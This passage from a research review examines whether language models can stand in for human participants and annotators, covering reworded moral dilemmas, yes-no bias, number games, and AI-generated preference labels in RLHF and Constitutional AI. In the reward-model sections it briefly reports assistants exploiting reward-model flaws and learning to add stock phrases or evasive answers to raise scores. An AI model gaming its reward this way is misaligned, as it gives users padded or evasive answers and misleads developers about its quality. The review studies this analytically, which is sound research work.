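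Relevance is a particular concern for the best GSS result, 72.8%, because that simulation was given all of the person's GSS answers except those it was predicting. When it predicted someone's confidence in one institution, it could therefore use their confidence in others. Park and colleagues searched for synonymous GSS questions and found none, but the answer to one question can help predict the answer to another even if the questions aren't synonymous.

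A reanalysis of the two waves of GSS answers and the simulations' answers could settle most of the dispute. Academic researchers can apply for both sets of data. They would subtract item means calculated from other participants, then split people's deviations into noise, general tendency and question-specific preference. They would report how much of the question-specific preference each simulation recovered, separately for attitudes and facts, leaving out questions that the interview had already answered. A further test, removing all questions on the same topic from the prompt, would need the unreleased transcripts, so the original team would have to run it. Three members of that team have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, which makes independent work on the rest more valuable.

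If interviews recovered only about a tenth of the question-specific part on attitudes, Ahn and colleagues' conclusion would extend to them. If they recovered three or four tenths, that would mean the Twin-2K-500 personas lacked relevant information or GPT-4.1 mini used it badly. On political attitudes, interviews raised the simulation's agreement from 0.16 to 0.28, while people themselves reached 0.56. These figures suggest a result above a tenth but well below what the simulations achieve on facts. The result for attitudes with related questions removed is the most relevant to developers, because few users will have already given their opinion of two answers a model has just written.

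## Reworded dilemmas and unfamiliar games: how models respond to new situations

A study published after a model's training cutoff can still closely resemble older ones. Some researchers have therefore changed familiar material so that the familiar answer is wrong, or chosen material that few people have written about.

### Moral scenarios with a few words changed

Moral judgment was an early success for simulated participants. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues reported in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023) that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's average ratings at 0.95. Each prompt contained four example scenarios and a new one to rate, according to *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, an online review of such studies. Kurt Gray, who worked on the GPT-3.5 study, asked in Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human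 behavior* (2023) whether anyone would still need to give the questions to people if GPT gave the same answers.

Dillion and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 had memorised the scenarios by giving it the beginning of one, and its continuation differed from the original. But even if the model hadn't memorised a sentence about humiliating an old man, its training data could still have included many similar sentences, nearly all of them disapproving.

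In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) altered the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by changing a few words in each, sometimes a single letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the originals or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both sets. They told both the people and the models that some behaviours might seem bizarre and that surprising words were not errors.

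| Original | Altered | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | ... to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | ... rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Took a shortcut on a marathon course in order to win | Ran on the course in order to win | −2.51 → +1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
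| Set traps to kill stray cats | ... to kill rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

GPT-4o-mini gave running a marathon to win about as harsh a rating as shaming an elder. Changing cats to rats did affect its rating, but it still rated killing rats as unethical.

The next table shows how closely each model's ratings correlated with people's and how far the ratings moved on average. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 experiments. The last row, calculated from the published averages, shows the results of a crude rule. It gives every good act in the original list the same positive score and every bad act the same negative score, and keeps those scores after the rewording.

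| | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, altered | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Rule that ignores the rewording | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0 |

The rule matches the models on the original scenarios because these describe acts that people find either clearly good or clearly bad, so sorting them into two groups is enough for a correlation of 0.99. On the altered versions, GPT-4o-mini does about as well as the rule, while Llama and Centaur do somewhat better.

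Some of the drop in correlation would have happened even if the model had been equally accurate on the altered scenarios. People's average ratings for those scenarios lie much closer together, and correlations tend to fall when there is less variation to predict. But GPT-4o-mini's average distance from the human rating, which doesn't have this problem, also rose from 0.9 to 2.8 points.

Counting only effect directions would have hidden the failure. With the rewording as the treatment, GPT-4o-mini's effects went in the same direction as people's in 24 of the 30 scenarios (80%). People's averages all moved towards the middle of the scale or past it, and a rating that starts near −4 or +4 has little room to move the other way. People's average crossed zero in eight scenarios, but GPT-4o-mini's never did. In four of those eight, people's new average was within half a point of zero, where a label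 of "ethical" or "unethical" means little, but in the other four it was more than a point away.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to text with similar wording, not similar meaning. The results for GPT-4o-mini fit this well, but Llama's ratings changed more than half as much as people's, so its ratings must have depended partly on meaning. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and a current model would probably detect that "rightfully" reverses the sense of a sentence, though it could still misestimate how strongly people object.

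Even on ordinary scenarios, a model's ratings can correlate highly with people's and still be too high or too low. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of how two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older text-davinci-003, and 940 people rated 60 situations. The correlations were high, but the ratings clearly differed in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

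### A human bias made stronger, and one that people lack

Many people judge harm caused by action as worse than the same harm caused by inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. 404 Media reports that the researchers also wrote everyday dilemmas inspired by a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

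The models showed stronger omission bias than people did. If this bias leads a model to recommend doing nothing when most people would step in, the model's label is wrong, even though the effect is in the right direction.

The models also had a yes-no bias, leaning towards one answer, usually "no". Rewording a question so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings could therefore reverse their advice. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed this bias across different prompts and types of dilemma, but people did not.

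A bias toward answering "no" is easy to confuse with a bias toward inaction. If the question is "Should I intervene?", either bias makes a model more likely to answer "no". Also asking "Should I stay out of it?" separates them, because "no" now means intervening.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested whether newer models still have a yes-no bias. He put 20 established moral dilemmas to ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with various amounts of reasoning, in 1.35 million trials. His method compares a question such as "Do you approve?" with its opposite, "Do you oppose?". Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the action when "yes" means favouring it, and p₋ the share when "no" does. Then

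stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says it approves of an action 30% of the time when asked whether it approves, and says it doesn't oppose the action 60% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Its stance is −0.10, slightly against the action, and its pull towards "yes" is −0.30, meaning it tends to answer "no". A developer who asked only one of the questions would record either 30% or 60% support, depending on the question.

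Every set-up Huang tested had at least one measurable bias of this general kind, but the biases differed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had a pull of −0.91, where −1 would mean answering "no" to both versions of every dilemma. Most of the pull came from the word "no" itself, and the rest from its position after "yes". Letting the model reason reduced the pull by 0.70.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off showed almost no pull towards either word. But when Huang labelled the answers A and B, the model preferred whichever label stood for the affirmative verdict, with a pull of +0.42. Swapping "approve" and "oppose" in a yes-no question would not have revealed this preference. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning had only small biases of every type, but Huang found no steady improvement with newer or larger models.

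Asking for the decision in free text helped. Huang had models from two families classify the replies, and the classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored. The resulting stances correlated with the tested models' own numerical ratings at a median of 0.87. A developer can use this method to find out what a model favours, but the results don't show that people favour the same thing, because Huang compared each model's answers only with its other answers.

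### An obscure game

Moral scenarios are everywhere in a model's training data. The 11-20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012, is much less famous. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. This gives the first player the following payoffs:

| First player asks for | Other asks for 20 | Other asks for 19 | Other asks for 18 |
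|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 | 39 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 | 18 | 38 | 18 |
| 17 | 17 | 17 | 37 |

Asking for 20 is the simplest choice. Someone who expects that should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The request therefore suggests how many steps ahead a player is thinking.

Arad and Rubinstein also tried two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the costless version, every request below 20 pays 17 plus any bonus, so undercutting further costs nothing extra. These are the percentages of people who made each request:

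| Version | 11–16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (108 people) | 20 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Cycle (72 people) | 7 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| Costless (53 people) | 16 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the basic version 1,000 times each. Every model's answers differed significantly from people's. The more advanced models mostly chose 19 or 20, while GPT-3.5 spread its choices more widely than people did. Changing the language of the instructions, or telling the model to play as a human or as a rational player, also changed its choices, although the rules stayed the same.

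GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their choices in either variant. Gao and colleagues count this as a failure only in the cycle version, because they say people's choices in the costless version did not differ significantly from those in the basic one. The percentages above suggest otherwise, since more than three times as many people chose 19 in the costless version. A model that always picks 19 would match the most common human choice in both variants without responding to the rules, and a researcher who tested only those two games might think it understood them.

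The models still did not match the human results when given demographic personas, which might make asking one model the same question 1,000 times a fairer comparison with asking 108 different people. Showing the models examples of human choices did not fix the mismatch either, and Centaur also failed. Only a GPT-4o fine-tuned on the human results matched them, and Gao and colleagues think it merely copied them.

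The models also couldn't recite the rules of the game when asked. They could recite the rules of classic games that test the same kind of reasoning, and other researchers had found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in one of those games. This is indirect evidence that familiarity helped with the classic games, but it doesn't prove that memorisation was the cause, because the games also differ in other ways.

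### Agents tuned on one game and tested on others

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, used the same game to show that models can predict play in new games if researchers prepare them well. They wrote ten prompts for GPT-4o, most of which described how many steps ahead the player thinks, and then found the mixture of prompts that best reproduced the 108 human choices in the basic game. That mixture gave 47% of the weight to players who vary between one and three steps, and 34% to players who vary between zero and five.

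They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

error = sum over choices of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

Here P is the share of people who made a choice, and Q is the share of simulated players who made it. The error is 0 when the two distributions are identical. An error of 2.7 means the simulation gave people's choices, on a geometric average, about 7% of the probability with which people made them, and an error of 0.3 means about 74%.

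| Simulated players | Basic game (used for tuning) | Cycle | Costless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 2.7 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Mixture of reasoning levels | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Mixture of players who always pick one number | 0 | Above 0.95 | Above 0.93 |

The last row shows that a good fit in one game may not carry over to others. Manning and Horton told each of these players to pick a fixed number, then chose the mixture of players that matched the human percentages. This mixture fit the human data perfectly in the game used for tuning but did worse than untuned GPT-4o in both variants. The mixture of reasoning levels did well in all three games because its instructions still apply when the rules change.

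Manning and Horton then tested the tuned players on four games for which no human data existed. Three were versions of the earlier games with numbers from 1 to 10, and one used numbers from 1 to 7. The researchers collected the simulated choices before having 955 people play. The tuned players' error was 53 to 73% lower than that of GPT-4o without instructions. In two of the games, the tuned players also predicted the new participants' choices better than Arad and Rubinstein's human data did.

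The largest test drew on 883,320 games, which Manning and Horton generated by varying the range of numbers, the points and the conditions for the bonus. For example, both players might get the bonus if their numbers add up to an even total. The tuned players, built months before these games existed, played a random sample of them. In that sample, 4,249 people played 1,490 games, with about three people per game. None of their answers were used in the tuning.

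The tuned players' most common choice was the one that a person made 24% of the time, and one of their top three was right 53% of the time. Random guessing would have achieved about 9% and a little over a quarter. Manning and Horton also compared how much probability each method gave to people's actual choices. The figures below are geometric averages, and the last column is calculated from the middle one:

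| Method | Tuned players' probability relative to this method | This method relative to equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 times | 0.79 times |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 times | 0.82 times |
| Game-theoretic equilibrium | 1.38 times | 0.88 times |
| Every choice equally likely | 1.22 times | 1 |

The cognitive hierarchy model is a standard theory of players who think different numbers of steps ahead. Manning and Horton had to calibrate it with results from older games. The tuned players beat every alternative, but by this measure the first three methods did worse than treating all choices as equally likely, because they often gave high probabilities to choices people didn't make. The tuned players had only a modest advantage over equal probabilities. In a game with 12 options, it amounts to giving a person's actual choice a probability of about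 10% instead of 8%.

The results are still better evidence of transfer than anything from the moral scenarios. Manning and Horton preregistered the games and nearly all of the comparisons. They also chose the games at random, so the average result should hold across the whole set they drew from. Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company whose website hosts their simulated players, so an independent replication would be useful.

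The method also needs a theory of what drives people's choices. Arad and Rubinstein had already shown that steps of reasoning explain people's choices in the 11-20 game well. When Manning and Horton instead offered the model historical figures, the tuning gave 89% of the weight to Julius Caesar and barely reduced the error. Nobody has an equally compact theory of why people prefer one chatbot answer to another.

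### Four kinds of novelty

"New" can mean several things, and a success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence about the others.

| What is new | Example in preference labelling | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same two answers with "Which is better?" changed to "Which is worse?", or an answer in which one word reverses the advice | Cheung and colleagues, Huang, Schröder and colleagues |
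| Option | A response that nobody has rated | Manning and Horton, for moves and rules in number games |
| Event | A question about a law passed after the model's training | None of the studies above, though Pew's polls included such questions |
| Kind of choice | A decision unlike any on which people's choices are on record | None, though Gao and colleagues come closest |

A model should keep its answer when only the form of a question changes, and change it when the meaning does. Sonnet 4.5 failed the first requirement when it reversed its verdict after "approve" became "oppose", and GPT-4o-mini failed the second when it kept its verdict after "shame" became "shave".

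A new event is a different problem, because the model may lack the relevant facts. A news summary in the prompt can supply those, but not how people reacted to the news. With a new kind of choice, people themselves may not have settled views. Manning and Horton's games are less novel than that. Their rules vary a lot, but in every game two players pick whole numbers to earn points.

### Whether success on familiar experiments carries over

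A model that has matched people in many experiments may have learned how people respond, or only what they usually say about familiar material. On Schröder and colleagues' original scenarios, a rule that only sorted good acts from bad ones scored as well as the best models, so more scenarios of that type would not have shown which of these the models had learned. To find out, researchers have to include cases where the familiar answer is wrong.

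Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical result by van Rooij and colleagues: in simplified form, no practical procedure can learn from observations alone to respond like a human to every possible input. Any model trained this way must therefore fail on some inputs, though they may not be inputs anyone cares about. Models evidently do transfer to new situations in some cases, since GPT-4 predicted unpublished survey experiments well and Manning and Horton's players did better than chance in games that had never existed before.

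Unfortunately for alignment, developers most need simulated judgments on new cases, such as things assistants have only recently become able to do. One such case is whether an AI agent that finds signs of fraud in a user's files should tell anyone. A model has probably read arguments about this, but few people have faced the choice.

People may also disagree more about such cases. In Schröder and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of people's ratings averaged 1.6 points for the original scenarios and 2.2 for the altered ones, so even a perfectly predicted average would be a less accurate guide to any one person's rating of an altered scenario.

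One objection to simulation is that if every new use requires checking against people, a researcher might as well just ask people. Manning and Horton's design offers a partial answer, because it checks a random sample and draws conclusions about the rest. A developer with a million pairs of responses could pick 1,500 at random, show each to three people, and estimate how often the model's label agrees with a person's choice across the whole million. The precision of this estimate depends on

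variance of the estimate = (variance between pairs + variance within a pair ÷ people per pair) ÷ number of pairs

Adding pairs reduces both parts of the variance, while adding people to each pair reduces only the second. Asking a few people about many pairs is therefore better than asking many people about a few pairs.

The estimate would be an average, so the model could still be wrong about any one pair or type of request. The estimate would also apply only to the million pairs the sample came from. Once training changes the assistant's responses, the developer has to draw a new sample. Sampling works for new options as long as somebody can list them, but there is no list for an event that hasn't happened or a kind of choice that nobody has thought of.

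## Preference labels from language models in training

Developers have trained assistants on AI feedback since at least 2022. In comparisons, people often liked these assistants about as much as ones trained on human labels, and sometimes more. But in much of this work the model judged responses without simulating anyone, so the results are only partial evidence about simulated participants.

### From two responses to a trained assistant

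Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared AI and human labels directly. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF is the same method with AI feedback.) Their procedure had five steps:

1. Take a request and two responses to it.
2. Put them in a prompt that explains the task and ends with "Preferred Response=".
3. Read off the probabilities that the labelling model gives to continuing with "1" and with "2", and rescale them to add up to 100%. The label might be 60% for the first response and 40% for the second.
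4. Train a reward model whose scores reproduce these probabilities.
5. Train the assistant by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Labelling models, especially small ones, tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A model that always picked the first response would end up at 50–50, so its bias would produce an uninformative label instead of a wrong one.

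### Judging, predicting and imitating

A label of 60% can mean different things, depending on what the model is supposed to be doing:

| The model's task | Possible instruction | The label is wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by a written principle | Choose the less harmful response | The chosen response is more harmful |
| Predict the average annotator | Choose the response most people would prefer | Most people prefer the other one |
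| Imitate a named person | Choose the response this user would prefer | This user prefers the other one |

A language model's preference label is a claim about people when the model predicts or imitates their judgments, but not when it applies a written principle. People still have to choose the principle, and others may reject it.

The wording of a prompt doesn't always show whether the model's labels are meant to predict human choices. In their simplest prompt, Lee and colleagues only asked which response was better, but they treated the labels as predictions because they measured success by agreement with human annotators. Conversely, under one of the principles used in Constitutional AI, described below, the model picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. This label isn't a prediction about anyone, since there is no actual group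 of people whose choices could prove it wrong.

Judging by written criteria has since become more common. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers now also use AI judges to score responses against rubrics, mainly in areas where answers cannot be checked automatically. AlpacaFarm (Dubois et al., 2023) is closer to simulation, because it replaced human annotators' labels with model-made ones so that researchers could compare training methods cheaply. That purpose only requires the labels to rank the methods correctly, even if many individual labels are wrong.

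### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, was the first large test of training with preference labels from a language model. The researchers wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. They had a model criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then fine-tuned another model on the rewritten ones. A labelling model then compared pairs of responses, using one of 16 written principles picked at random each time. This produced 182,831 harmlessness labels. For helpfulness, the researchers kept 135,296 human comparisons, so people still supplied over 40% of the preference data.

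"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested language models' judgment on 438 pairs of responses. When the largest models reasoned before answering, they came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. However, the researchers wrote the pairs and decided the right answers themselves, so the test measures agreement with their standards rather than a wider population's.

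Crowdworkers then talked to the finished assistants and chose between their responses. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the assistants trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels. Part of this advantage probably arose because the assistants trained on human labels were evaluated by a different standard from the one used in their training. The people who labelled their training data were asked only to choose the more harmless response, which rewarded evasion. The crowdworkers doing the evaluation were told to prefer a response that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless.

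Lee and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they changed only the source of the labels. Google's PaLM 2 labelled the pairs, and human evaluators judged the results against a baseline, the assistant before reinforcement learning.

| | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels that agree with the human label | 78% | 69% | 72% |
| Assistant trained on AI labels beats baseline | 71% | 63% | |
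| Assistant trained on human labels beats baseline | 73% | 64% | |
| AI-label assistant beats human-label assistant | 50% | 52% | |
| Harmless responses: AI labels, human labels, baseline | | | 88%, 76%, 64% |

The two assistants were statistically indistinguishable on summaries and helpful replies, but the one trained on AI labels was significantly better at giving harmless replies. Lee and colleagues also estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

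An agreement rate of 78% may sound low when guessing gives 50%, but people disagree too. In the summary data, two annotators chose the same response 73 to 77% of the time. Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that annotators find it independently with probability a. Two of them then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

For this to be 75%, a must be about 85%. A labelling model that is right with probability m agrees with one annotator with probability

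m × a + (1 − m) × (1 − a)

For this to be 78%, m must be about 90%, so the model's label would be better than a single person's. This estimate of m is probably too high, because the 78% covers only pairs on which the annotators were highly confident. It is also meaningless for pairs where tastes differ and neither response is right.

Using a less accurate labelling model made surprisingly little difference to the trained assistant. The smallest version of PaLM 2 agreed with people on only 62.7% of the summary pairs, but the assistant trained on its labels still beat the baseline 68% of the time, not significantly less than the 71% achieved with the more accurate labelling model. In another test, more accurate labels did produce a significantly better assistant, but Lee and colleagues compared only two assistants in that test, so they don't draw a firm conclusion. The harm from a given number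 of wrong labels depends on which labels are wrong and by how much.

### How an exaggerated label changes the assistant

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If responses A and B have scores rA and rB, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Let p be the share of labels that favour A. Training penalises the reward model by −ln P(A over B) for each label favouring A, and by −ln(1 − P(A over B)) for each one favouring B. The average penalty is lowest when P(A over B) equals p. Putting p into the formula and solving for the difference gives the reward gap already used for Pew's synthetic polls:

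rA − rB = ln(p / (1 − p))

If 60% of people prefer A, the reward gap is ln(1.5) = 0.41. If the model's labels favour A 90% of the time, the gap is ln(9) = 2.20. Both sets of labels favour A, but the model's labels make the gap more than five times as large as it should be.

The assistant doesn't simply learn to maximise the score. As Liu and colleagues explain, developers normally subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, because an assistant that moves too far can exploit flaws in the reward model. They maximise

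average reward − τ × (Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model)

where a smaller τ means a weaker penalty. With only two possible responses, the best solution is

odds of A after training = odds of A before × exp((rA − rB) / τ)

This table shows how often the trained assistant would give response A:

| τ | Starts at 50%, gap 0.41 | Starts at 50%, gap 2.20 | Starts at 5%, gap 0.41 | Starts at 5%, gap 2.20 |
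|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 7% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99% | 11% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 98% | Over 99.9% | 75% | Over 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, an assistant that starts out giving A 50% of the time ends up giving it nearly always, even if the labels are exactly right. Accurate labels therefore don't guarantee that the 40% who prefer B will ever see it. Exaggerated labels have the same effect under a stronger penalty too, and they can make the assistant usually give a response that the starting model rarely gave.

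Exaggerating the gap between two responses can also override other things the developer cares about. Suppose B is more accurate, so the developer adds 1 point to its score. B then scores higher if A's lead was the correct 0.41, but not if it was exaggerated to 2.20.

Bai and colleagues ran into this problem. When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 100%, and the assistants trained on them gave more extreme responses. Forcing every label into the range from 20 to 80% helped slightly, and 40 to 60% worked better. In the formula, a label of 99% produces a gap of 4.60, while the 40 to 60% range limits every gap to 0.41. The drawback is that the gap for an outrageous response can be no larger than the gap for a response that is only slightly worse than its alternative. Labels produced without reasoning didn't need this treatment, since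 their probabilities were already fairly realistic.

Simulated participants would probably need some such correction, given how often they inflate effect sizes in experiments.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that people prefer A 60% of the time and that a labelling model reverses a random fraction e of the labels. The share favouring A becomes

½ + (1 − 2e) × (p − ½)

If 20% of the labels are reversed (e = 20%), a response that people prefer 60% of the time is preferred in 56% of the labels, and the reward gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24. The two responses are still ranked correctly as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of the gap more precise, and a weaker penalty can compensate for the smaller gap.

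Suppose instead that the labelling model is biased towards longer responses by the equivalent of 1 point, and B is longer. The gap is then 0.41 − 1 = −0.59, so only 36% of the labels favour A. More labels would only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer. The reward model may also learn to add a point for length, and the assistant would then write long responses to every request, even when people want a short one.

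Agreement rates don't distinguish random errors from systematic ones. If people choose the longer response in 80% of pairs, a labelling model that always picks the longer response will agree with them 80% of the time, and so will one that reproduces their choices but reverses a random fifth of its labels. With enough labels, the model with random errors would train a useful reward model, but the other would train one that only measures length.

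Lee and colleagues' smallest labelling model may have done so well because its errors were random, particularly as swapping the order of the responses had already dealt with its preference for one position. Bai and colleagues saw what looks more like systematic error. After too much training, their assistants added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to harmful requests. A kind phrase might well improve one reply, but the assistant learns to add it to every reply if doing so always raises the score.

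Such problems can appear late, because the reward model learns from responses written before training changed the assistant. To address this, Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had the labelling model rate each new response from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from the usual method with the same small labelling model. But direct rating doesn't correct the labelling model's biases. If the model overrates length, it will do so in the new responses too.

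### One score for two groups

Even perfect labels of the average preference lose information when developers pool them. These two populations produce the same labels:

| Population | Labels for A | Reward gap | If the assistant always gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 0.41 | Everyone gets their choice 60% of the time |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 60% | 0.41 | 60% always get their choice and 40% never do |

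A reward model trained without labeler identities can't distinguish these populations, however many labels it gets. In the second population, it treats a firm disagreement between two groups as a mild shared preference. If the labels come from a model that gives every simulated person the majority answer, as Pew's digital twins often did, even the 40% of labels for the other answer disappear.

The same ambiguity affects the evaluation of finished assistants. Lee and colleagues' 50% result for summaries could mean that the evaluators saw little difference between the assistants, or that half of them clearly preferred one and half the other. Developers can find out which by recording who gave each answer, and can then also try to predict each person's preferences.

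### Judges for particular users

In 2024, Dong, Hu and Collier asked in the title of a paper whether a language model can be a personalised judge. Their prompt gives the model a user's demographic details and asks which response that user would prefer. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested this prompt on real choices by users of PRISM and compared it with methods that learn from a user's earlier choices. They also used Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models on their own requests. The figures below are the shares of choices that methods based on Llama 3.3 70B predicted correctly:

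| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that knows nothing about the user | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Judge given the user's demographics | 53.9% | |
| Judge given some of the user's earlier choices | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Reward model trained on many users' choices, without personalisation | 63.5% | 71.5% |
| The same reward model with a persona for each user | 64.0% | 72.2% |

Demographics made no real difference here, although they raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 51.7 to 55.0%. A person's earlier choices helped more, with each additional choice raising accuracy by about 0.8 points on Chatbot Arena. Training on other people's choices gave the highest accuracy, and adding personas to that made no significant difference.

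The scores are low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only the pairs on which five AI judges strongly disagreed, which removed the easy cases and pushed any AI judge towards 50%. This selection may have lowered the trained reward models' scores less, so the gap between them and the judges is probably smaller on ordinary requests. Comparing judges with and without information about the user is fairer, and that information adds a few points at best. Stronger models didn't change this much. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 56.5 to 57.8% on PRISM when given a persona and examples, and it got slightly worse on Chatbot Arena.

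The personas were not very specific to individual users. Ryan and colleagues had a model compare each persona with what the user had said they wanted from an AI assistant. The 70B model's personas matched the right user 56% of the time, but also matched a random other user 46 to 47% of the time. This fits the finding that digital twins recover little of people's question-specific preferences.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer. A classifier identified the annotator 57% of the time from a single annotation, compared with 25% by chance, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations. The annotators evidently had stable habits, but prompting a model with 50 examples imitated those habits poorly. Fine-tuning a separate model for each annotator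 worked better.

The models in that study were small, and the task was not preference labelling. Much of what identified the annotators was how they wrote their explanations, including how long the explanations were. A model could copy a person's style of explanation and still choose the response that person likes less.

### Votes on real answers

People also show what they like by voting on answers online. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked answers by votes within each question, because raw vote counts depend heavily on how many people saw the question. They tested whether AI judges could reproduce the ranking for four answers at a time.

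The judges mostly failed to match the votes, with average rank correlations ranging from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude. They identified the most popular of the four answers 8 to 16% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the judges favoured something voters didn't, unless ties in the judges' ratings counted as misses.

Language models seem to misjudge what makes an answer popular. Zhang and colleagues asked models from four families to write answers aimed at different levels of popularity. When aiming for a more popular answer, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real answers, however, explicit reasoning went with slightly fewer votes, while emotional appeal and memorable phrasing went with more. A statistical model trained to predict popularity from the features of the AI-written answers had no predictive value on real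 ones, with a correlation of −0.07.

An AI judge that prefers AI-written answers does not necessarily misunderstand what people want. Zhang and colleagues showed 100 people an AI-written answer next to a real one of the same popularity level. In 60.4% of 134 comparisons, people said they would rather endorse the AI answer, even though they nearly always thought the real one looked more human. Asking both questions on the same screen may have influenced their choices, and with so few comparisons, the true figure could be anywhere from 52% to 68%.

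Votes and side-by-side choices therefore measure different things. Early answers and jokes may collect votes for reasons that have little to do with which answer a person would pick if they had asked the question. A developer who wants labels for an assistant should care more about side-by-side choices, and the models' preference for explicit reasoning may not be a bad guide to those. Zhang and colleagues compared the judges with votes but not with the choices of the 100 people, so they didn't test this directly.

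### Human labels are poor too

Defenders of AI feedback can reply that human labels are themselves a low standard. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence for this. When the same annotator in PRISM had rated nearly identical material more than once, the scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale about 20% of the time. One annotator saw an assistant answer "Hello" with a short greeting on three occasions and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

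They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests are. It contains three pairs of requests that mean the same thing but are worded differently. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

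These errors were systematic. Less consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

The 18.6% figure shows that the label often depends on which annotators a developer includes, but not that the filtered labels are better. Somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select harsh raters instead of careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models.

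Lee and colleagues' results on harmless replies support the defenders of AI labels. The AI labels disagreed with 28% of the human labels, yet people found the assistant trained on AI labels more harmless than the one trained on human labels. Errors in the human labels probably caused at least some of the disagreement. Bai and colleagues' older data, in which people rewarded evasive answers because of how the task was worded, also support this explanation.

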